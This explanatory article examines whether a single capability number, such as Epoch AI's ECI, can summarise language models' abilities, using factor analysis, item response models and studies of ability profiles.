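# Whether one number can summarise a language model's capability

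## What a single capability number is and what it must do

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a request. The same model may write software, answer chemistry questions and draft contracts. People who build, buy or regulate these models often want to know how capable a model is overall. A single capability number is one value per model meant to represent that overall capability.

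Evaluators build these numbers from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The testing company Artificial Analysis calculates its Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine benchmarks. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives knowledge work, coding, science and a general category a quarter of the weight each. The research organisation Epoch AI produces the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by fitting a statistical curve to models' scores on many benchmarks, which places the models on one scale.

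People want a single capability number largely because individual benchmarks become less useful for comparing leading models as scores approach the maximum. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) traces this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. Since 2024, leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%, close to the limit set by errors in the questions. Harder tests then replace the old one, but there is no obvious way to compare scores on the two. A single number must make such scores comparable and rank models that never took the same tests. To be useful for decisions, it must also give some information about tasks outside the benchmarks.

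### From a question to a percentage

GPQA Diamond is a benchmark of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, part of a public library of benchmark code, includes a sample question about which of four energy gaps would let a physicist tell apart two short-lived quantum states. The evaluator puts the question in a prompt, the text that the model receives, which here includes an instruction to reply with the word "ANSWER" and one letter from A to D.

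The evaluator must also choose the test setup, which is the software, instructions, tools and settings the model runs with. One setting is the temperature, which controls how much randomness there is in the model's choice of words. Others are whether the model may reason at length before it answers and how many times each question is run. Setups vary even for a test as simple as GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public implementations of it, which have four different prompt templates and default temperatures from 0 to 1.

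A short program usually searches the model's reply for the answer letter and awards one point or none. This can distort the result, because a reply in the wrong format earns nothing. Epoch AI measured a mean of 15% for Yi-34B-Chat over 16 runs for this reason, although random guessing would average 25%. Free-form answers need a judge, either a person or another model, and several components of the Artificial Analysis index rely on model judges.

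The points are then converted to a percentage. In the Inspect Evals results, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.7%, or 142 correct answers out of 198, with a standard error of 3.2 points. The standard error measures how much a score typically varies by chance. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 65.2%, with a standard error of 3.4 points. The gap of 6.5 points is about 1.4 times the combined standard error if the two errors are independent, so these results alone are weak evidence that one model is better than the other, even at GPQA.

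### The score matrix

A score matrix is a table of percentages with models as rows and benchmarks as columns. Real score matrices have many gaps. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks, with scores in 42% of the cells. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), whose method underlies the ECI, has 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fill about a fifth of the cells. Gaps like these make a plain average misleading, because a model that wasn't tested on the hard benchmarks gets too high an average.

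Even a complete table may not reduce well to one number. Suppose four invented models, P, Q, R and S, score as follows on four invented benchmarks (in per cent).

| Model | Maths | Coding | Science | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 82 | 79 | 74 | 69 | 76 |
| Q | 75 | 70 | 66 | 61 | 68 |
| R | 57 | 55 | 50 | 46 | 52 |
| S | 50 | 45 | 43 | 38 | 44 |

Every column puts the models in the same order, so someone who knew only the last column could rank them correctly on any of the four benchmarks. They could also guess most individual scores to within a few points. Now suppose the same averages came from different scores.

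| Model | Maths | Coding | Science | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 86 | 81 | 70 | 67 | 76 |
| Q | 54 | 52 | 86 | 80 | 68 |
| R | 70 | 65 | 38 | 35 | 52 |
| S | 38 | 34 | 54 | 50 | 44 |

Here the models' order changes from subject to subject. Q's average is 16 points above R's, but R beats Q by 16 points in maths, so a buyer who wanted a model for mathematical work and went by the average would wrongly rank Q above R. S has the lowest average but beats R in science and law.

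### Correlation, principal components and factor analysis

The two tables differ in how their benchmarks correlate. Correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that measures how closely two columns rise and fall together. In the first table, every pair of benchmarks has a correlation above 0.99. In the second, maths and coding still correlate almost perfectly, as do science and law, but the correlation between maths and science is exactly zero.

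A principal component condenses all these pairwise figures. The analyst first puts each column on a common footing, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its spread, and then looks for a weighted sum

*G* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + *w*₃*z*₃ + *w*₄*z*₄,

where each *z* is a model's adjusted score on one benchmark. The squared weights must add up to one, and within that limit the analyst picks the weights that spread the models' values of *G* as widely as possible. The result is the first principal component, and the share of the total variation that it captures shows how much of the table one number can keep. For the first table that share is over 99%. For the second it is about 52%, and nearly all of the remainder belongs to a second component that contrasts maths and coding with science and law.

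The first component's share depends on which benchmarks are in the table. Adding ten more maths tests to the second table would make the first component close to a maths score and raise its share, even though the models had not changed.

Factor analysis resembles principal component analysis but assumes that scores are produced partly by a latent ability, which is unobserved and which the analyst infers from the scores. Each benchmark score is this ability multiplied by a weight, or loading, for that benchmark, plus a remainder specific to the benchmark. In symbols, *x* = *Lf* + *e*, where *x* holds the scores, *L* the loadings, *f* the latent abilities and *e* the remainders. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that principal components amount to the same equation with *e* set to zero. If an odd answer format lowers some models'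 scores on one benchmark, it therefore distorts the principal-components estimate of their ability, whereas factor analysis can assign the effect to *e*.

A general factor is a single dimension that accounts for most of what scores on different benchmarks share. High correlations across all benchmarks can still leave claims about specific abilities unsupported. Kearns notes that if a maths benchmark correlates no better with other maths benchmarks than with a geography quiz, the scores do not support the claim that mathematical ability is separate. Finding a dominant component or factor also does not show what causes it. Krakauer distinguishes the statistical regularity from the claim that a single capacity inside the models produces it.

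### Item response models

An item response model predicts success from a test-taker's ability and a test's difficulty on one shared scale. Psychologists developed these models for exams. The simplest of them, the Rasch model, gives the probability of a correct answer as

1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *b*)),

where *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question and *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%. With ability one unit above difficulty it is 73%, with two units 88%, and with ability one unit below it is 27%. Richer versions multiply the difference by a discrimination value, which expresses how sharply success on a question rises with ability.

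*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) stresses that a plain average treats all questions alike. Suppose that model X scores 60% on an easy benchmark of difficulty −1, and model Y scores 60% on a hard one of difficulty 1. Their averages are equal, but the Rasch curve, applied to whole benchmarks, puts X's ability at about −0.6 and Y's at about 1.4. The analyst can only know the two difficulties if the tests are linked, most simply because some models took both, so overlap in the score matrix is important.

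Two language models can also receive different ability estimates after answering the same questions with the same accuracy. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports two models with 83.3% accuracy but ability estimates of 1.2 and 0.6, because they answered different questions correctly. This gap appears only under formulas that give some questions more weight than others. Under the Rasch model, the number of correct answers on a given set of questions fixes the estimate. The ability estimate therefore depends on the analyst's choice of formula as well as on the language model's answers, and Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, conclude that evaluators should state which theory of capability their score presupposes. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) defines "ability" as performance within a stated benchmark domain and test protocol,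 not general intelligence.

The type of scale determines which comparisons between capability numbers are justified. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. An interval scale also gives the size of the gaps, like degrees Celsius, where a rise from 10 to 20 is as large as a rise from 20 to 30. Percentages correct have equal steps as a measure of questions answered correctly, but not necessarily as a measure of ability. On the Rasch curve, for example, moving from 50% to 73% is the same gain in ability as moving from 73% to 88%. An item response scale has equal steps only to the extent that the assumed curve is right, and a different curve could stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others without changing the order. It is therefore safer to say that P is ahead of Q than that P leads Q by twice as much as Q leads R.

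### Common shifts and interactions

So far each cell of the matrix has held one fixed score, but that score might have been different if the evaluator had chosen another wording, other software or another judge. How much harm this does depends on whether the change affects all models alike.

Suppose that models P, Q and R score 76, 68 and 52 on a benchmark with its standard wording, and 70, 62 and 46 with a terser one. Each model has lost six points. This is a common shift, a change that is the same for every model. The order and the gaps stay the same, so a comparison goes wrong only if it mixes wordings. For example, comparing P's 70 with Q's 68 makes an eight-point lead look like two. Now suppose the terser wording gives 66, 71 and 52 instead. P has lost ten points, Q has gained three and now leads, and R has not changed. This is an interaction, which means that the effect of a test condition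 differs between models and so can change their order. Adding the same correction to every score cannot remove it.

A score can be written as the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the model, an effect of the condition, an interaction between the two, and chance. Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics, estimates the size of each part. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates it on simulated data in which three language models grade 120 requests written by learners of English. In this example, the learners' texts are being measured, with the language models as judges.

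Repeated runs of one judge with one prompt agreed closely (reliability .91 to .94). But when Kishore also counted the choice of prompt and judge as sources of error, the coefficient for ranking the texts fell to .74. The coefficient for absolute scores, which also counts shifts that affect every text's score, was .67. Interactions between text and judge made up 9.5% of the variance, compared with 6.7% for run-to-run variation and other unexplained error. Five runs of one configuration raised the ranking coefficient only to .78, while four calls spread over two prompts and two judges raised it to .88.

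Since Kishore chose the sizes of these effects, they illustrate the method but are not evidence of how large interactions are in practice. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated interactions for five real models, though for safety scores rather than capability. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the random variance, so a model's standing depended heavily on which safety benchmark was used, but five models are very few for such an estimate. Interactions can also arise between models and single questions. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) captures these by adding to the Rasch model a distance between each model and each question. The larger the distance, the lower the predicted chance of success.

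At some point interactions become so large that the score no longer describes the model. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), a study of models' expressed preferences, offers a way to locate that point. It divides the variation in a model's preferences that depends on the measuring instrument by the sum of that variation and the variation that is stable across instruments. A ratio near one means the measurement describes a pairing of model and instrument rather than the model alone.

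### Repeatability, dimension and purpose

People debating single capability numbers often conflate three questions, though answering one does not settle the others: whether the measurement is repeatable, whether ability has one main dimension, and whether the number serves a given purpose.

Repeatability depends on what is supposed to repeat. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ clearly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider population. Models may also answer inconsistently when given the same question again, and an average can hide this. A set of models averaged roughly 83% on two reasoning tasks, but NIST found that their answers to individual questions were more consistent on one task than on the other.

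The number of dimensions along which models differ is separate from how reliably a test measures those differences. An evaluator could rerun the tests in the second invented table a hundred times, get the same scores each time, and still need two numbers to describe the models. Or models might differ along only one dimension, but a short, noisy test could still measure it badly.

A capability number must also suit its purpose. Kishore designed simulated judges to give longer texts higher marks than human graders did. Checks of reliability and of agreement with human graders all failed to reveal this flaw, and only a direct test for the effect of length did. A number is also not guaranteed to be useful just because one dimension explains most of the variation in scores. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that the first principal component held 79.4% of the variance in leading models' scores,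 but structural and predictive tests disagreed about the validity of economic benchmarks. A number can also be useful for one purpose even if its premise is false. Ho and colleagues say that no single number cleanly captures a model's capabilities, but they use one because it is simple and gives informative results about the pace of progress. The same number might still be a poor guide for a law firm choosing between two models.

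Different answers to these questions lead to three views of the single capability number. Its defenders hold that models which do better on one benchmark tend to do better on the rest, so one number keeps most of the information in the scores about how models differ. Others hold that a model has several distinct abilities, and that only an ability profile, which gives a separate value for each, can explain its successes and failures and predict how it will do on unfamiliar tasks. The University of Cambridge's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) describes the work of one team that holds this second view. A third view is that a score belongs to a model together with the wording, tools and judge that produced it, and that neither one number nor a profile describes the model apart from these.

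## The case for one number: benchmark scores rise and fall together

The case for a single capability number rests on a practical problem with individual benchmarks and on the observation that their scores rise and fall together. The problem is that a benchmark stops distinguishing between leading models once they all score near full marks, as has already happened on MMLU. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to reach this point, called saturation, within one to three years. A benchmark is just as uninformative about models far below its level. Ho and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0%, although GPT-2 was much more capable.

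Models' scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. Defenders of a single number argue that this makes a shared scale possible, so their case depends on how similarly different benchmarks rank models.

### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI measured how closely the benchmarks in its public collection agree. It kept only benchmarks that shared at least five models with every other benchmark it kept, which left 17 (or 15, according to its notes on the analysis). It then calculated each pair's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models and equals 1 when the two benchmarks rank them identically. Epoch AI preferred this measure because scores bunch together near the top and bottom of a benchmark, so two benchmarks can rank models in the same order even if their scores aren't linearly related.

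The median rank correlation was 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks by hand into maths, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. As a rough guide, if scores follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.79 means that the better of two models on one benchmark also does better on the other about 80% of the time. At 0.68 this happens about 75% of the time, and with unrelated benchmarks 50%. An evaluator who wanted to know how models rank in maths would learn almost as much from a typical coding test as from a second maths test. Epoch AI takes these correlations as a sign of a common factor behind AI capabilities, and says they motivated the ECI.

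The figures have two weaknesses, both of which Epoch AI acknowledges. Some of the correlations rest on very few models. With only five, swapping the first and third places lowers a perfect rank correlation to 0.6. The correlations also depend on the range of release dates. One measure, the time horizon estimated by the evaluator METR, covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 above GPT-2 XL, so benchmarks that cover such a long period tend to correlate well with each other. Fiction.liveBench, which tests how well models follow long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, which leaves more room for its rankings to differ from those of other benchmarks. The median of 0.73 therefore reflects both how consistently benchmarks rank different generations of models and how consistently they rank direct competitors.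 Someone choosing between this month's models needs to know the second.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, studied a much larger sample and analysed it with the methods psychologists use for human intelligence tests. In March 2024 they downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Many were slight variants of one another, and counting them separately could distort the correlations. Ilić and Gignac removed the most redundant ones with a clustering program, then removed models that had similar names and the same number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). This left 591 models. Two looser versions of the filter, which kept 1,599 and 2,415 models, gave very similar results.

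The 12 tests covered reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. The models' scores on every pair of tests correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.73 and a range from 0.35 to 0.99. People's scores on different mental tests also correlate positively, but the average correlation is typically 0.45 to 0.50. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance in the models' scores, compared with 40 to 50% in human samples. This share is the average of the tests' squared loadings on the factor, and the mean loading was 0.81.

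However, a general factor was not enough on its own. Ilić and Gignac had expected one general factor and four narrower ones, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. A model with a single factor fitted poorly. The model they accepted had a general factor for all 12 tests and a weaker second factor for the knowledge and reading tests, and it allowed for three pairs of tests that were especially alike. The 65.6% figure comes from this model, so it supports a dominant dimension rather than a single one.

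The tests were also rather similar. Nine of the 12 consisted of questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, and none measured spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac accept that this may have inflated the general factor. Test length also mattered, because longer tests contain less random error and can therefore correlate more strongly. Among the six shortest tests, the mean correlation was 0.63, still above the human figure.

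Some of the low correlations may understate the agreement between benchmarks. The lowest, 0.35, was between two sets of questions from the same elementary maths test. Models averaged 31% and 33% on them, not far above the 25% that guessing would give. When most models score close to the guessing level, chance has a large effect on their order, so a low correlation is poor evidence of separate abilities. Most of the models sampled were also small, with a median of about 7 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for today's leading models.

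### From correlated scores to a shared scale

High correlations suggest that a shared scale could work, but they don't place any model on it. To do this, Ho and colleagues begin with a deliberately simple assumption. A model's score on a benchmark rises in a straight line with its capability, except that a benchmark far too hard for it gives 0% and one far too easy gives 100%. They then smooth the two corners into an S-shaped curve:

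predicted score = 1 / (1 + *e*^−*α*(*C* − *D*)).

Here *C* is the model's capability, and *D* and *α* are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, this is the Rasch curve, applied to the percentage score on a whole benchmark instead of the chance of answering one question correctly. Ho and colleagues use whole benchmarks because results for individual questions are often unavailable, and requiring them would have left a much smaller range of tests.

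An invented example shows how the equation connects models tested on different benchmarks. Model A scores 73% on an easy benchmark and 27% on a hard one, and both benchmarks have a slope of 1. On the curve, 73% corresponds to a capability one unit above the benchmark's difficulty, and 27% to one unit below it, so the hard benchmark is two units more difficult than the easy one. If the analyst sets the easy benchmark's difficulty at 1, model A has a capability of 2 and the hard benchmark has a difficulty of 3. Model B was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 50%, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty, 3. This is two units above the easy benchmark's difficulty, so B should score 88% on that benchmark. The analyst can now compare B with models tested only on the easy benchmark.

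Real benchmarks have different slopes. A steep slope means scores climb from low to high over a small range of capability. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ECI compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
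|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Scores rise from 20% to 80% over about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore better separates models whose ability is close to its difficulty, but WeirdML remains informative over a wider range. A rise of 20 percentage points can mean very different amounts of progress on the two benchmarks, which is one reason defenders of the ECI prefer it to a plain average of scores.

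### Fitting the index to an incomplete table

The analyst knows only the scores, and has to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Ho and colleagues start with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. A program then adjusts these values to minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a mild penalty that discourages extreme values. It estimates 253 values from the 1,324 scores.

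Empty cells in the score matrix add nothing to the sum, so the missing scores don't have to be estimated. To keep enough overlap between benchmarks, Ho and colleagues left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. They found similar results when they varied this rule, although looser versions produced more outliers.

Usually no value of *C* matches all of a model's scores, so the program has to compromise. Suppose that model B also takes the easy benchmark and scores 73% instead of the predicted 88%. The hard benchmark implies a capability of 3 and the easy one a capability of 2. If the difficulties stay fixed and the penalty is ignored, the sum of squared errors is smallest at about 2.75. This is closer to the value from the hard benchmark because the curve is steepest around 50%, where a small change in capability changes the predicted score most. The estimate therefore depends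 most on benchmarks close to the model's own level, even though the analyst hasn't chosen any weights by hand. The differences between actual and predicted scores are called residuals. Model B scores about 6 points above its prediction on the hard benchmark and 12 points below it on the easy one.

The scores don't determine where zero falls on the scale or how large its units are. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave all predictions the same, and so would doubling these values and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For the published ECI, Epoch AI instead sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. An ECI of 140 is halfway between these two models and has no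 meaning apart from such comparisons. Epoch AI warns that a model's value may shift slightly as new results for other models come in.

Epoch AI has also changed the fitting since the paper. It now uses Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single best one. The published ECI is the mean of this range, and comes with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. The new method allows for some benchmarks being noisier than others and for less scatter near 0% and 100%. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, since a score of 99% shows that a model is well above a benchmark's level but hardly by how much.

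In Epoch AI's data on the trend in leading models, o1-mini has an ECI of 136.6 (interval 133.0 to 138.0) and o3 has 147.1 (interval 145.3 to 148.5). The index clearly separates these two models, but the intervals are wide enough to make a one-point lead between rivals doubtful. The top score also rises quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* page, Google's model ranked first of 147 when it came out in November 2025. It now ranks 59th of 248 with an ECI of 153, while the best model has 173.

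### How much of the table one number recovers

The size of the prediction errors is a direct check on whether one number keeps most of the information. If models differed in many unrelated ways, even the best-fitting single capability value would predict their scores badly. Ho and colleagues report the fit for each benchmark as *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the benchmark's average. The mean *R*² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Based on the mean squared error over the whole table, predictions typically miss by about 10 percentage points. That is small compared with the gap between weak and strong models, but leading models often differ by less than 10 points on a benchmark.

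The largest prediction errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability value predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests whether models can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated more on coding and Google DeepMind more on tasks that involve images.

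Ho and colleagues also tested whether their results depended on the choice of benchmarks. Changing the benchmark that fixes the scale usually made very little difference to the estimates. When they repeated the analysis 100 times with random selections of benchmarks, the median rate of improvement was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 in the main analysis, and 95% of the rates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. However, these selections all came from the same collection, which Ho and colleagues think leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The test therefore gives little idea of what would happen with a very different collection.

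Another objection is that developers train their models to do well on famous benchmarks, which would make scores rise together without any general improvement. Ho and colleagues tested this by comparing recent benchmarks on which leading laboratories had published results with recent benchmarks on which they had not. Models' capability estimates were 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about a fifth of a year's progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the result was not statistically significant. With only 19 benchmarks, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

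Defenders can also point out that the method uses no information about release dates, developers or computing power, yet it places newer models above older ones in roughly the order users would expect. The capability of the best models also rises at a fairly steady rate. These results make it unlikely that the scale is just an accident of the curve-fitting. They are weaker evidence that it measures something beyond benchmarks, because published scores also shape users' opinions of models.

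### Tracking progress with one scale

Defenders of a shared scale value it mainly because it lets them track progress for longer than any one benchmark lasts. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improve by 0.55 units a year, which is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They also combined capability estimates with data on training to estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. That estimate is very uncertain, with a range from no improvement to fiftyfold. On the ECI scale, Epoch AI found that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this kind of reasoning gained 6 points a year.

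A long series of values might also reveal a sudden acceleration in AI progress. Ho and colleagues tested this on simulated data in which the pace of improvement doubled. Under realistic conditions, their method detected the change within two or three months. But it raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of simulations where the pace stayed the same, so they recommend using it only to flag cases for further investigation. In the real data, they found that the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024.

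Anthropic uses a version of the index to check whether AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors, which could make capabilities grow faster than people can manage. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of the method in Anthropic's evaluation of its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, but most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so the link between the two sets of scores is weak, and Anthropic's values are not directly comparable with the public ECI.

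Anthropic checks for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the index before a chosen model and another after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. For Claude Mythos Preview, the ratio was 1.86 with the break at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 with the break at Claude Opus 4.6. Both ratios suggest faster progress, but the estimated speed-up depends heavily on where the break is placed. The new model's position on the index was also uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic attributed the faster progress to advances by human researchers.

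Anthropic later used the index in a formal risk decision. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) concluded that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress. One reason was that Mythos 5 was about as far above the long-term trend as Mythos Preview had been, whereas self-reinforcing acceleration should have widened the gap. Anthropic also relied on its staff's experience that the model was not close to replacing its researchers.

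The amount of data behind such values can vary between releases. Anthropic used 11 evaluations for Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 25 for earlier launches, according to the statistician's commentary *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) compares the trend in the ECI with pretraining loss, which may be a rival measure of progress.

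Google DeepMind has its own index, the General Capability Index, and has examined the same risk. Google concluded in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that AI was automating some parts of AI research and development, but that the work as a whole had not accelerated significantly.

### What the defenders do not claim

Defenders of a single number accept that models differ in more than one way. Ho and colleagues say that one model may beat another at coding but lose to it on tasks with images. They claim that such reversals are limited enough for one number to predict most scores fairly well. Epoch AI's analysis of nearly the same data found a second component, on which Claude models stand out as strong at coding and weaker at vision and maths.

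Epoch AI compares the ECI to an IQ test, which is meant to capture a broad ability that helps with many tasks rather than skill at any one. A highly specialised model may therefore have a low ECI despite being very capable in its field. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It scales them to match the general index, so a model with a general ECI of 155 and a maths ECI of 160 does as well on maths benchmarks as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

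These indices show that some differences between developers last for years. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that most generations of Claude have done better on software benchmarks than their general ECI would suggest. They have done worse than it would suggest in maths, although by no more than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A software company that chose a model by its general ECI alone would therefore tend to underrate Claude.

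The statistical case also does not depend on a particular explanation of why scores rise together. Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability" because they consider it unresolved whether language models have intelligence or only achievement, meaning expertise acquired through training. Ho and colleagues suggest extending their method to several dimensions to see whether distinct abilities emerge.

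## The case for several dimensions: ability profiles

Researchers who favour ability profiles accept that benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together, but they have two objections to reducing the scores to one number. A total hides a model's strengths and weaknesses, so two models with equal totals may fail at different tasks. A narrow set of benchmarks also makes ability look simpler than it is, because statistical analysis can find only abilities that the benchmarks test and that vary between models.

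### Three factors, eight factors and four axes

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, were among the first to try to count the abilities behind benchmark scores. They used the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public set of language-model tests. The models came out between 2020 and early 2023 and included several versions of GPT-3. Scores on different tasks had a mean correlation of 0.56, lower than the 0.73 that Ilić and Gignac later found in their own data.

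Burnell and colleagues chose three factors, using a procedure that balances fit to the data against simplicity. Comprehension accounted for 33% of the variance, language modelling (how well a model predicts the next piece of a text) for 31%, and reasoning for 17%. The factors were correlated. The correlation between comprehension and reasoning, for example, was 0.51.

The best evidence that the factors were distinct came from instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuned models tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but lower on language modelling (−0.50). In a single number, the gain and the loss would partly cancel, so an evaluator would not see that tuning had changed the model in opposite ways.

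The sample was small, and the three-factor model fitted it poorly. Its comparative fit index was 0.70, and analysts usually want at least 0.90. A Bayesian analysis, which works better with small samples, also produced three factors. But the reasoning factor may depend heavily on two models. The two largest InstructGPT models had reasoning scores of 3.58 and 3.11, and none of the other 27 scored above 1.04.

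In a later study with more models and tasks, *From Benchmarks to Skills* (first titled *IQ Test for LLMs*), Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors. They tested 60 models on 44 tasks and averaged each score over three prompts. They kept only factors that explained more variance than a single task contributes, and aimed for the factors together to explain 85% of the variance. The eight factors include general language understanding, long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning.

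Maimon and colleagues then checked whether the choice of eight factors was arbitrary. Some skills merged or disappeared with six or seven factors, and the extra factors were redundant with nine or ten. When they removed a random 30% of the models, the factors rotated by less than 14 degrees, where 0 would mean no change and 90 no resemblance. They also give an example of a total hiding differences in skill. Two models had almost the same rating, 1322 and 1316, on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, but their scores on the eight skills differed substantially.

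The ECI has also had a four-dimensional extension since 2026, motivated by human test results. Most people do almost perfectly on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI and close to chance on GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale can't place people above these models on ARC-AGI and below them on GPQA.

The extension gives every test-taker, human or AI, four abilities. Each benchmark has four weights, which express how much each ability counts there. Leaving aside an allowance for guessing, the predicted score is

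1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ + *a*₃*θ*₃ + *a*₄*θ*₄ − *D*)),

where each *θ* is an ability, each *a* is the benchmark's weight for that ability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty. Because the formula adds up the abilities, a strong one can make up for a weak one. The four axes that emerged correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long practical tasks such as software work, and older question-answering tests. As of August 2026, the leading models were ahead of every group of human experts on the science axis but behind the experts on the puzzle axis. The choice of four was partly a matter of what the data allowed. With three axes, repeated runs of the fitting program settled on different solutions.

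### Why the counts disagree

These results differ from one another and from the single general factor that Ilić and Gignac reported. The ADeLe Team, a research group that builds ability profiles, blames two features of AI testing for such disagreements.

One difficulty with using factor analysis on language models is that the population of models keeps changing. Factor analysis works on differences between test-takers, so it can't detect an ability that all of them have or all of them lack. Suppose every model released in 2020 fails at long division, models released in 2023 vary widely, and every model released in 2026 succeeds. An analyst could find a long-division factor in the 2023 data but not in the 2020 or 2026 data, although the ability itself has not changed. Human abilities have a much more stable structure, which is one reason factor analysis has worked better in psychology.

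The tests also cover too little. Psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence, while AI researchers usually work with whatever benchmarks have enough scores. The ADeLe Team notes that Epoch AI found its second component using mostly reasoning and maths benchmarks.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, obtained one of the clearest single-factor results but took it as a reason to distrust the benchmarks. They analysed scores from Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten benchmarks. They tested for the number of factors by comparing the real data with random data, and found support for only one. That factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and the benchmarks' loadings on it ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, to 0.94 for GPQA Diamond.

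Haznitrama and colleagues conclude from this that many current benchmarks measure the same thing and miss more basic abilities, though someone who favours a single number could cite the same result as strong support. To test for these abilities, they adapted three tests that psychologists use on people. In one of them, Raven's Progressive Matrices, the test-taker chooses which of eight options completes a grid of patterns with one missing. On the image version, the open-weight model Qwen3-VL-235B solved 49% of the puzzles and GPT-5 solved 28%, compared with about 81% for people. Across the ten models they tested, scores on these puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks.

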